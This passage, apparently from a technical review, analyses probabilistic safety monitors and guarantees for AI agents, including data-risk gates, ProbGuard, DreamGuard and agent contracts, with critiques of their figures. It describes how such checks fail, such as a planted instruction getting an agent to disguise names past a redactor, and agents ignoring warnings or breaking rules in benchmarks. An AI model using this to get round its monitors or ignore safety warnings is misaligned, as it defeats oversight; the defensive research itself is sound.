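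At limits of 50% and 80%, the semidefinite program again had perfect recall, and its lowest precision was 98.3%. The precision is more informative, because the proof guarantees perfect recall but doesn't prevent the program from blocking too much. But both figures come from small tasks and from risk limits far higher than most companies would accept for a leak of personal data, so they are little evidence of how the program would perform on a 20-step plan with a limit of 1%.

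The sampling method's 60% recall exaggerates the harm from assuming independence. That method drew each probability at random between its lower and upper bounds, while the exact program could use the upper bound. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues repeated the Intercode test with the upper bounds, recall rose from 60.0% to 95.8% at the 20% limit and from 70.2% to 83.0% at the 50% limit. Most of the shortfall at the 20% limit therefore came from the random draws rather than from assuming independence.

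Assuming independence can also cause unnecessary blocks. In a version of the test with strongly related files, the sampling method's precision fell to 60.6%, compared with 98.2% for the semidefinite program. For example, if two files each have a 15% chance of being sensitive and are always sensitive together, merging them leaves the risk at 15%. Assuming independence gives 27.75%, which is above the 20% limit.

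The paper attributes this result to positive correlation, but that alone cannot explain it. If the correlation only has to be zero or positive, independence is still possible, so the worst case could not be lower than the independent figure. If it has to be strictly positive, the risk could still come arbitrarily close to that figure. The exact program must have used a stronger assumption, perhaps that related files are either all sensitive or all clean.

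The semidefinite program took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 seconds on ATBench, while Praline took 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. On six analyses of cryptographic software with more complicated dependencies, the semidefinite program took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.3. A delay of a fraction of a second before sending an email is acceptable, but the calculation slows as the trace grows.

### Long traces and merged files

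Solko-Breslin and colleagues name long traces as the main limitation, because the worst-case risk can rise to 100% even when every starting risk is small. The risks add up as in the standard chain, so merging 20 files at 1% each gives a worst-case risk of 20%, and merging 100 gives 100%. A gate with a 5% limit would allow a file merged from five such sources but block one merged from six.

To prove a smaller upper bound on the risk, the developer needs either lower starting risks or reliable information about how those risks are related. A better algorithm would not help, because no smaller bound follows from the individual probabilities alone.

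Yes-or-no labels have a similar weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how labels can spread until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. It proposes labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. The risk calculated here measures probability instead of amount, so a 20% risk means a 20% chance that a file contains sensitive data, whether that is one name or a thousand.

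The order of operations also affects the bound. Suppose an agent has 100 sensitive files and a redactor that fails on 1% of files. If the agent redacts each file and then merges them, the worst-case probability of a leak is 100 × 1% = 100%. If it merges the files first and redacts the result, the rules give min(100%, 1%) = 1%.

Most of that improvement may not be real. A merged document has many more names to find, and one missed name is enough for a leak. If the developer measured the 1% on ordinary files, it does not apply to a document 100 times as long. Walia and colleagues counted a narrative as a failure if it contained a single missed detail, even in 10,000 words. A developer who wants to redact merged files would need to count failures the same way, on documents of similar length.

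As with ChainCaps, the result also depends on correct descriptions of the tools. If a developer marks a command as creating a clean file when it copies an old one, the gate calculates a risk of zero. Some ordinary commands are hard to classify because they run other commands, and agents often write new scripts that nobody has described. The probabilities cover uncertainty about files and redactors, but not about the rules.

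### Attackers and changing failure rates

The method accounts for an attacker who knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates, and who can plant instructions for the agent. But it assumes that the attacker cannot make the tools fail more often. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this assumption could be justified if the tools receive only trusted input or if they resist the changes an attacker could make, but they do not test either condition.

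An attacker could get names past the redactor without having access to it, by planting an instruction that tells the agent to disguise the names in a.txt before redacting it, for instance by spelling them unusually. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting personal information, found that Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft, caught only 7% of disguised details and 2% of partial ones. If the redactor in the four-command example missed 93% of disguised names, the worst-case risk would be 100%, but the gate would still calculate 30%.

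Failure rates can also change without an attacker. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the best detector missed 21.3% of personal details in text that differed in style from its training data. The miss rate for locations was 54%. A Clopper-Pearson limit computed from 300 tidy documents would not apply to such text.

If an agent rewrites a blocked file, the new version inherits the original's risk, so rewriting alone cannot lower the calculated risk. Redaction can lower it, but the agent may rewrite the file in a way that makes the redactor more likely to fail. The developer should therefore measure the redactor's failure rate on files that agents have rewritten after a block, or count redaction as a safeguard only when the redactor runs on the original file.

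## ProbGuard: predicting violations with a learned Markov chain

ProbGuard (Pro2Guard in earlier versions) uses recordings of earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule later in its current run, so that someone can intervene before that happens. It addresses violations that depend on what the agent does next, whereas probabilistic data tracking measures the risk in data the agent already holds.

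*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household robot whose owner asks it to prepare dinner. The robot turns on the stove to boil water. While the water heats, the robot gets a second task, such as fetching a package from the porch, and leaves the kitchen. The safety rule forbids the robot from being out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

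Neither turning on the stove nor leaving the room breaks this rule. The violation occurs when the ten minutes run out, and a gate that only blocks actions, like AgentSpec's, may have no action to block at that moment. The robot has to turn back before then, while it is still following the rule.

### From recorded runs to a chain

The developer first reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no variables. For the stove rule, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away from the kitchen for at least ten minutes. Three variables have eight combinations, but some are impossible because the robot can't be in the kitchen and away from it at the same time. Each possible combination is a state.

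The software then counts how often one state follows another in the recordings. In the paper's example, 184 recorded steps start with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, and 31 of them end with the stove on. The estimated probability of that transition is therefore 31/184, or about 17%. The states and their transition probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state.

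A rare transition may never occur in the recordings, and a plain count would give it a probability of zero. ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the developer considers possible, a method known as Laplace smoothing. If nᵢ recorded steps start in state i, nᵢⱼ of them lead to state j, and kᵢ transitions from i are possible, the estimate is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

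With 30 recorded steps from a state and three possible transitions, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. This avoids assigning zero probability to a real danger that hasn't been observed, but the 3% comes from the method, not the data. With so few observations, a developer can't use this estimate to tell whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%.

### Solving a small chain by hand

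The following transition probabilities are invented. "Stove off" ends the episode safely, and "over the limit" is the violation.

| Current state | Next: cooking | Next: away | Next: stove off | Next: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (stove on, robot in the kitchen) | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Away (stove on, robot gone for under ten minutes) | 40% | 50% | 0% | 10% |

Let c be the probability of ever reaching the violation from "cooking", and a the same probability from "away". Each equals the average risk of the states that may come next:

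c = 0.6c + 0.1a

a = 0.4c + 0.5a + 0.1

The first equation gives c = a/4. Putting this into the second gives a = 0.1a + 0.5a + 0.1, so a = 25% and c = 6.25%.

The risk from "away" is higher than the 10% chance of a violation at the next step because the robot may stay away longer, or return and leave again. From "cooking", a violation can't happen at the next step, but one run in sixteen will eventually end in a violation.

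During a run, the monitor looks up the risk of the current state. The risk rises from 6.25% to 25% when the robot leaves, falls back to 6.25% if it returns, and drops to zero when it turns off the stove. Adding these figures over the steps, as one would add the miss rates in the standard chain, would be wrong because each figure already covers the rest of the run.

The calculation assumes that the episode ends when the stove is off. If the robot kept cooking meals forever, it would be certain to break the rule eventually, however small the risk per meal. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models office and programming agents with a chain that has five risk levels but no safe end state. The long-run probability of a violation is therefore 100% from every level, so the paper calculates the risk within a fixed number of steps instead. In the stove example, the risk within five steps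 is 3.8% from "cooking" and 21.1% from "away".

### Warnings and halts

ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. In the stove example, that probability is 93.75% while the robot cooks and 75% while it is away. ProbGuard therefore intervenes once the robot has left the kitchen if θ is 90%, but never intervenes if θ is 70%.

The intervention can be a halt, a request for human approval, or a warning added to the language model's instructions. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the transition that makes it risky. The model then replans its next action, but it can ignore the warning.

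If the chain is correct and a halt is itself safe, halting limits the risk of a run to at most 1 − θ. A run that starts below the threshold θ stops immediately. Any other run starts with a risk of at most 1 − θ, and halting can't add paths to a violation. Unlike with Ray's calibrated gate, the developer doesn't have to divide the permitted risk by the number of steps.

Halting is not always safe, though. If a robot halts on the porch with the stove still on, the stove stays on, so the developer needs another response, such as turning it off remotely or calling the owner.

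This limit does not apply to warnings, because a warning changes what the agent does next. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded the runs before deployment, using no agents that received warnings, and ProbGuard does not update the chain afterwards. A halt leaves the agent's behaviour up to that point unchanged, so the recordings still describe that behaviour. But a warned robot might go straight back to the stove or finish its errand first, and the monitor would calculate a risk of 25% in both cases.

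Because the chain stays fixed, the software can calculate the risk of every state in advance. Looking up a state's risk took about 28 milliseconds for a chain with 16 states, while calculating it from scratch took 430 milliseconds on average.

### What the sampling guarantee covers

The transition probabilities are estimates, so the calculated risk may be wrong. Under ProbGuard's theoretical (ε, δ) guarantee, the calculated risk is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues set ε to 10 percentage points and δ to 5%. A calculated risk of 25% would then mean a true risk between 15% and 35%, with 95% confidence.

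That margin is wide for a safety limit. To be confident that the true risk is at most 10%, a developer would have to intervene whenever the calculated risk was above zero. Reducing ε to one percentage point would make the margin usable but can require about a hundred times as much data.

Even the wide margin requires far more runs than the 30 per scenario that the researchers recorded. They chose 30 to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data. In the driving tests, a guarantee for a single safety rule would require between 185 and 1,016 runs. For the household tasks, a stronger guarantee that covers every rule in a standard logic would require between 530 and about 100,000. The guarantee therefore does not cover any of the risks the monitor calculated in the tests.

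The smallest of these figures, 185, is the number needed to estimate any single percentage to within 10 points at 95% confidence. The chain has no advantage over simple counting if its transition probabilities are plain frequencies from complete runs, because its risk estimate at the start of a run is then exactly the share of recorded runs that ended in a violation. If 2 of 30 runs did, the chain gives 6.7%. If none of the 30 did, it gives zero, although the true risk could be as high as 9.5%.

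The chain becomes useful in the middle of a run, where there is less data and the guarantee for the start of a run does not apply. In the stove example, only a quarter of runs leave the kitchen, so 30 recordings would include about eight that do. If two of those eight ended in a violation, the 95% confidence interval for the risk after leaving the kitchen would be 3% to 65%.

The stronger guarantee needs so much data because small errors in a chain's transition probabilities can cause large errors in the calculated risk. Suppose that at each step a car has a 0.1% chance of crashing and a 0.1% chance of arriving, and otherwise drives on. Its total risk of a crash is 50%. If the developer underestimates the crash probability as 0.05% per step, the calculated risk is 33%, which is 17 percentage points too low.

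The real driving chains are worse because the car stays in the same state at more than 99.9% of steps. The researchers consider the stronger guarantee impractical there. For household tasks, they report that errors can grow up to 481-fold. At that factor, their formula would require more than 12 million visits to each state, so even 100,000 runs would be too few unless each run visited every state more than 100 times on average.

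### What more recordings cannot fix

The guarantee assumes that the agent's behaviour follows a Markov chain, because it compares the learned chain with a true one. In the stove example, this assumption may fail because the state "away" does not record how long the robot has been gone. Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of returning in each minute. When it has just left, the chance that it will stay away for more than ten minutes is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. After nine minutes, the chance is 80%. A chain with a single "away" state gives the same risk in both cases, and more recordings make that estimate more precise without separating the cases.

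Adding a countdown to the state solves this problem. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use one for traffic laws, such as the rule that a car must start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The countdown starts at 100, falls by one every tenth of a second, and leads to a violation state if it reaches zero. It needs no extra recordings because it depends only on elapsed time. A countdown would also turn "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" into a rule with a definite moment of violation.

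*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two checks for whether a chain's memory is too short. The first tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is known. The second compares the chain's predicted completion times with the observed ones. On 15 simulated data sets in which the previous state did matter, the first check rejected the chain every time and the second never did. A chain can therefore reproduce the overall timing of runs and still be wrong about the next step. The paper leaves tests on raw agent recordings to future work.

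Dhodapkar and Pishori analyzed recordings of 357 runs of Claude models on simulated tasks, and a statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current state matters for predicting the next one. Using the previous state as well raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%. The practical effect was small in this case, since a monitor that also used the previous state caught the same share of violations with the same share of false alarms.

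The type of task mattered far more. With all tasks pooled, an agent at the "mild" risk level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps. The chance was 85% for research and communication tasks alone, and below 5% for system administration and debugging. A developer who used the pooled chain would badly misjudge the risk for all of these tasks, and could not detect the error from the width of the confidence interval, however much data they had.

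Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore built a separate chain for each type of task. The monitor caught 36 of 38 violations in the test and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. But predicting from the task type alone would have worked about as well. Over all the recordings, flagging every communication and data-handling run would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). All 100 communication runs counted as violations, partly because the labels count any email sent after reading sensitive data as a leak, whatever it contains. So the result is weak evidence that the chain itself can distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones.

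ProbGuard depends on variables that an expert has chosen for the task. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it without these variables, using only the type of the agent's latest action as the state, and tested whether it could predict which customer-service and programming runs would fail. Its average AUC was 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method, which also uses features such as message lengths and error rates, reached 82%. The comparison concerns failed tasks rather than safety violations, and it comes from the developers of a rival method. However, they used the best of 20 settings for ProbGuard on each data set, so its low score is probably due to the poor choice of state.

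### Household tasks: safety mostly through stopping

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on tasks from SafeAgentBench, the household benchmark that AgentSpec's developers also used. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini controlled the agent. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated unsafe rate that would result from stopping runs at random until the same share remained.

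| Response and threshold θ | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt at 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 31.7% |
| Halt at 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 25.4% |
| Halt at 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 10.4% |
| Halt at 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 5.3% |
| Warn at 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 25.1% |

The strictest setting cut the unsafe rate by 94%, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. Without a monitor, the completion and unsafe rates add up to 100%, so presumably every run ended in completion or a violation. With halting at 90%, only 13% of runs ended in one of these ways, so the monitor stopped about 87%. Stopping 87% of runs at random would have reduced the unsafe rate to 5.3%. The chain halved that figure, so it does carry information about risk, but most of the improvement came from stopping so many runs.

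With warnings at a threshold of 90%, the agent completed more tasks and had fewer unsafe runs than with halting at 50%. It completed 47.74% of tasks with warnings, compared with 59.38% without a monitor. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* incorrectly reports the ratio of these two rates, 80.4%, as the share of tasks completed with warnings.

The results also fit the theoretical difference between halts and warnings. Halting at 70% and 90% should keep the risk below 30% and 10%, and the measured rates were well within those limits. The two lower thresholds don't test this, because the agent met their limits even without a monitor. With warnings at 90%, the unsafe rate was 14.07%, above the 10% limit for halting.

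### Driving: early warnings and false alarms

The driving tests ran Apollo, a self-driving system built from neural networks and hand-written rules, in a simulator. Apollo contains no language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI agents. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used seven scenarios that led to a collision or a broken traffic law, and measured how far ahead of the violation the monitor first gave a warning. They also ran the monitor on safe drives to count false alarms.

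| Threshold θ | Safe drives flagged | Longest warning | Scenarios with under one second of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 15.84 s | 3 of 7 |
| 50% | 75% | 23.02 s | 2 of 7 |
| 70% | 100% | 38.66 s | 1 of 7 |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe drive, so an alarm there did not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At the threshold without false alarms, the monitor still warned before every violation, by up to 15.84 seconds. But in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation, too late for the car to react.

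The false alarms also cast doubt on the calculated risks. At a threshold of 50%, the monitor should warn only when a violation is more likely than not, yet it warned on three quarters of the safe drives. The researchers attribute this to the strict threshold and to estimation errors. Another likely cause is that they learned the chains from a collection of scenarios designed to produce violations, which would overstate the risk of ordinary drives.

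The ProbGuard paper also compares its monitor with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close values such as speed and distance are to breaking a law. At a setting that produced no false alarms, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver at its most sensitive setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The comparison does not show which monitor is better because it lacks REDriver's false-alarm rate at that setting.

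*Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the evidence for ProbGuard as very low because it covers only two domains. The survey suggests using such forecasts for early warnings and keeping hard blocks for severe violations that a gate can identify with certainty. This would avoid much of the downside of halting, but the guarantee would cover only the violations that the hard blocks can prevent.

### DreamGuard: a learned risk state

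*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written variables with a learned state, a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network updates after every step. Before an action runs, the network predicts the state that would follow and gives it two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that has built up over the run. A high danger score blocks the action. A high combined score puts it on hold, for example when no single step looks dangerous but the run as a whole does.

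Lin and colleagues train the network to recognise danger early by labelling the steps shortly before a dangerous action as partly risky, with lower values for earlier steps. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to guess which variables matter, but nobody can interpret the state. The scores are also not probabilities of a violation, so a threshold on them does not correspond to a permitted risk.

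Lin and colleagues calibrate DreamGuard's thresholds to limit false alarms. They take the highest score from each of a set of safe runs and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of new safe runs should exceed it. This puts no limit on how many violations DreamGuard misses, however carefully the developer calibrates it. Ray's gate does limit misses, because it applies the same kind of method to known violations.

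Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated the network on Dhodapkar and Pishori's recordings. On other runs from that collection, it flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones, although the task type may again explain part of this result. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, it flagged fewer unsafe runs (76.9%) and more safe ones (29.4%). The limit on false alarms applies only to runs like those used for calibration. A developer who moves DreamGuard to new tasks needs new safe runs to restore that limit, and labelled unsafe runs to measure how many violations it misses.

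## Probabilistic contracts between components

ProbGuard and DreamGuard learn from recordings of complete runs, so a developer who replaces one part of an agent may have to record the whole system again. Contracts offer a way to test the parts separately and calculate the risk of the whole. A contract consists of an assumption, the condition a component's input must meet, and a guarantee, what the component delivers when that condition is met. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent whose contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation details and guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit.

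In assume-guarantee reasoning, contracts can be combined when one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. This can extend a binary guarantee over a whole run. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent proposes a proof with each tool call, and every accepted call must start in a compliant state and end in one. As with the spending cap, the whole run therefore complies, whatever the agent requests. The theorem assumes that the models used in the proofs cover every state the run can reach, including states caused by outside events.

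### Multiplying the rates

When components can fail, the guarantees become probabilities. Let A be the event that the first component delivers its condition, and B the event that the second one succeeds. If P(A) is at least 1 − ε₁, and P(B given A) is at least 1 − ε₂, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≥ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂).

Suppose the office assistant has a reader, which turns each invoice into a payment record, and a payer, which makes the transfer. The reader produces a correct record for 99% of invoices, and the payer handles 99% of correct records properly. Both then succeed for at least 98.01% of invoices, so the risk is at most 1.99%. This calculation applies the chain rule behind conditional bounds to components instead of steps, and it does not require independence.

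It does require the payer's 99% to hold for the records that the reader actually passes on. Suppose the developer tested the payer only on domestic invoices. In use, 20% of the correct records concern foreign suppliers, and the payer gets 15% of those wrong because it confuses currencies. Its failure rate on correct records is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%.

Both components succeed 0.99 × 0.962 = 95.2% of the time, so the risk is 4.8%, more than twice the calculated limit. The foreign records are correct, so they satisfy the payer's assumption. But the assumption doesn't specify how often each kind of record occurs, and the failure rate depends on that.

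The developer could measure the payer on the reader's real output, or add "domestic supplier" to the assumption and send foreign invoices to a person. A third option is a guarantee that holds separately for every kind of record. If the worst kind has a 15% failure rate, the chain's guaranteed success rate drops to 0.99 × 0.85 = 84.2%.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies this approach to language-model agents. A contract lists starting conditions, rules for the agent's state and actions, and ways to recover from violations. The agent must never break a hard rule, such as a ban on revealing personal data. It may break a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers quickly.

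An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) over a session if, given the starting conditions, two statements hold:

- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it follows falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Bhardwaj gives p = 99%, δ = 10% and k = 3 as an example. By the union bound, both statements then hold together with probability at least 98%. Since p covers the whole session, the developer doesn't have to add up the risks of individual steps. However, an agent can satisfy the soft statement while spending 75% of its steps below the limit, if it repeatedly falls below for three steps and recovers for one.

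Bhardwaj also proves a limit on soft violations that the agent fails to repair. If each of T steps breaks a soft rule with probability 1 − q, and recovery fails with probability 1 − r, the chance of at least one unrepaired violation is at most

T × (1 − q) × (1 − r).

If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of a violation and recovery succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of an unrecovered violation is at most 1%. In Bhardwaj's 12-turn tests, recovery succeeded every time for two models but only 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3. At that recovery rate, the limit for the same 20 steps would rise to 16.6%.

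### The Drift Bounds Theorem

Bhardwaj's second main result concerns gradual changes in behaviour. A drift score D, from 0 to 1, combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with a measure of how far its recent mix of actions differs from a reference mix. The model for how D changes over time is

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise of size σ. The correction grows with D until it balances the drift at D = α/γ. The theorem shows that D settles into a normal distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ), and that in this state

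P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²) for any η > 0.

For example, with α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, the average drift is 0.1, and the chance that D exceeds 0.3 at a given moment is at most 4.1%.

The proof uses standard mathematics and applies to anything that follows the equation. The theorem's simplest consequence is that average drift stays below 1 if γ exceeds α, which is uninformative because the drift score D cannot exceed 1. The theorem also limits the score only at one moment and does not limit the probability of a serious violation during a run. With twelve equally weighted rules and the framework's default weights, breaking the rule against revealing personal data raises D by only 0.05.

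Under the equation, average drift should level off over time. Bhardwaj fitted the predicted curve to 12-turn sessions with four models, and it explained 49% to 75% of the variation. But drift for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12, and the other models also drifted more in the second half. This late rise is evidence against the equation, although Bhardwaj takes the results as confirmation. There were also no drift scores for agents without contracts, so the test can't show that contracts reduced drift.

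### Combining two agents

For contracts that always hold, Bhardwaj proves that two agents in sequence satisfy a combined contract under four conditions:

- The first agent's output is of the type the second expects.
- That output, together with a check at the handoff, meets the second agent's starting conditions.
- The second agent's rules forbid nothing that the first agent's rules allow.
- Any recovery by the first agent leaves a state the second can work with.

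As a sensible precaution, a developer may want to let the reader component open emails from strangers but forbid the payer component to do so. These two contracts would not combine under the theorem because they violate the third condition.

If the two agents satisfy their contracts with probabilities p_A and p_B, and the handoff works with probability p_h, the probabilistic version gives a combined probability of at least p_A × p_h × p_B. For five agents at 95% and four handoffs at 98%, this lower bound is 71.4%. Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition for this version, that if the handoff works, the second agent's success is independent of what happened inside the first.

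That condition does not solve the foreign-invoice problem, because p_B may still come from tests on different inputs. If the developer measures p_h and p_B on the first agent's compliant outputs, the product holds without the condition. A developer who has only the overall rates can use the union bound, which guarantees 67% for the five agents.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption. In 6,000 retail and financial tasks, one copy of a Mistral model handed its work to another copy, and program code scored both. Their counts give the following rates:

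| Event | Share |
|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 60.6% |
| Second agent succeeds, over all tasks | 62.9% |
| Second agent succeeds, given that the first did | 98.6% |
| Both succeed | 59.7% |

Multiplying the two overall rates gives 38.1%, far below the true 59.7%. Multiplying the first agent's rate by the conditional rate gives exactly 59.7%, by the definition of conditional probability. In the first paper, Bhardwaj warned that a shared model could make the product too optimistic, but the second paper proves that for two agents in sequence, a positive correlation makes it too pessimistic.

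The opposite is true when the second agent serves as a backup. Both agents failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Among the tasks where at least one failed, both failed on 90.0%. This share was still 79.5% when the second agent was a model from a different company. A bad handoff can explain some of these joint failures, but copies that never saw each other's work also tended to fail on the same tasks.

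Bhardwaj and colleagues also give a method that needs no assumption about how failures are related. Like the exact program for data tracking, it searches all the probability distributions that fit the measurements and reports the worst case. Four agents all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks. The method guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 24.6% when it used the success rates of single agents and pairs, and at least 41.2% when it also used groups of three. Counting the complete successes directly gives a lower limit of about 50%, so the method is mainly useful when nobody has run the whole system.

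Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can be much worse. In a simulation where such a model matched every individual and pairwise rate but not the true distribution, its 95% lower limit was valid in only 36% of trials with 250 tasks. This fell to 1% with 2,000 tasks because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

### What the contract experiments measured

Bhardwaj's enforcement software found every violation in 200 prepared scenarios. The scenarios already contained the facts the software needed, such as whether a text included personal data, so they tested the rule evaluator but not how well a judge would detect personal data in real text.

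The live tests consisted of 1,980 sessions. In the main comparison, seven models gave financial advice over six turns, with and without a contract. A language model judged their answers against twelve rules. The agents followed 97.3% of hard rules with contracts and 96.1% without. The improvement was statistically significant for two of the seven models.

These percentages are averages over rules and turns, while p is the probability that a whole session contains no hard violation. With a contract, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 94.6% of hard rules but still averaged 1.93 hard violations per session. GPT-5.2 had none in its 30 sessions with a contract. Even if those sessions were independent, they would support a lower bound on p of only about 90%, with 95% confidence.

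The soft-rule results are harder to interpret. Agents with contracts averaged 6.15 soft violations per session, compared with 0.10 for agents without. Bhardwaj attributes the difference to contracts making hidden violations visible. But he also writes that the same evaluator scored both groups against the same rules, which would mean that the agents with contracts behaved worse. In the second paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues write instead that the experiment's design ensured that almost no violations would be detected in the group without contracts. The comparison does not show that contracts improve behaviour under either account.

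In a further test, removing the recovery mechanism lowered an overall reliability index by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the number of recorded soft violations did not change. GPT-5.2 had 6.07 per session with and without recovery. The drop therefore seems to reflect the weight the index gives to recovery, not a measured change in compliance.

### Three layers for three kinds of information

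The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes contracts between layers of checks. Its example is a care robot that must visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current situation, and with how much autonomy. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer controls movement, for instance by stopping the robot when a resident steps into its path. If a lower layer finds a problem, such as rearranged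 furniture, it reports the problem upwards so that the user layer can revise the plan.

If the user layer's guarantee holds with probability p_U, and each later layer's conditional rate is known, the probability that all three hold is

P(safe) = p_U × P(operational holds, given user) × P(functional holds, given both).

If each factor is 99%, the result is 97.03%. If only the overall rates are known, the union bound gives p_U + p_O + p_F − 2, or 97%. Both formulas follow from probability theory, but the paper contains no experiments estimating the rates for an agent. Replacing the language model would require measuring the rates again.

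Another formula in the paper is wrong. It raises the 97% lower limit by adding the rates at which each pair of layers fails together. If all three layers use the same language model and fail in the same 1% of runs, the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1% = 100%, although the system fails in 1% of runs. Adding only two of the three pairwise rates gives a valid lower limit, which is 99% here.

The paper argues that the structure is required because the relevant information becomes available at different times. No check on the plan, however good, can establish whether a resident will later step into the corridor. A controller that receives only positions and speeds cannot determine whether the caregiver was authorised to give the instruction. The paper concludes that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either leave one kind of safety unchecked or rebuild the three stages inside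 a single component.

The first part of this argument is sound, because a developer can't certify a fact before the necessary information exists, so some checks must happen late. But one component could keep the instructions, read the sensors and run a check at every moment. Under the paper's argument, this component would count as three hidden stages, so the claim that separate layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition. Separate layers may still be easier to audit, but that doesn't make them necessary.

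The number of layers also depends on the kind of agent. The invoice assistant has no motors to control, and it gets new information with every tool result. Whether an email contains personal data is a policy question, but nobody can answer it until the assistant has read its sources and written the email. For systems with several agents, the paper itself suggests a fourth kind of information, messages between agents. The argument therefore supports checking again as new information arrives, but it does not establish that every safe agent needs these three layers.

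The paper also proposes robust contracts, whose guarantees weaken gradually when an input violates the assumption. A small violation would reduce the guarantee by at most a proportional amount, whereas any violation voids the guarantee of an ordinary contract. This would help with the payer's unfamiliar invoices, but it requires a way to measure the distance between two inputs or plans. Such measures exist for speeds and times, but not yet for the meaning of language.

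### From step checks to an organisation's target

An organisation may run hundreds of agents and care mainly about their combined harm. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a policy function to limit this harm. Before each action, the function takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns a probability of violation. A central policy engine uses these probabilities to keep expected violations across all agents within an acceptable limit, while the agents complete as many tasks as possible.

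The state of the organisation matters because some violations involve several agents. In one of their examples, a bank must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. The advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply contains related information. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a check that covers both paths can detect the violation.

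If each action's violation probability is correct given everything that happened before it, the expected number of violations equals the expected sum of these probabilities over the actions that go ahead. For example, an organisation that runs 500 episodes of 20 steps a day takes 10,000 actions a day. With an average violation probability of 0.01% per action, it should expect one violation a day. To reduce that to one every 30 days, the average must fall to about 0.0003%.

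A fixed threshold for each action does not enforce such a target. If the gate allows every action with a risk below 1%, the organisation could have up to 100 violations a day, and more if the agents take more steps. The policy engine therefore has to account for both the number of actions and the risk of each one.

A limit on the expected number of violations also allows many violations on the same day. An average of one a day could mean one every day, or 365 on a single day when the same planted instruction reaches every agent and none for the rest of the year. An organisation that could not survive 365 violations in a day needs a separate limit on the probability of many violations at once.

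Kaptein and colleagues present their framework as conceptual and report no experiments. They call calibrating the risk estimates an open problem. If the true risk of each action were ten times the estimate, the organisation would have ten times as many violations as it planned for, even if the policy engine worked as designed.

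## Agent graphs: dividing a risk budget among agents

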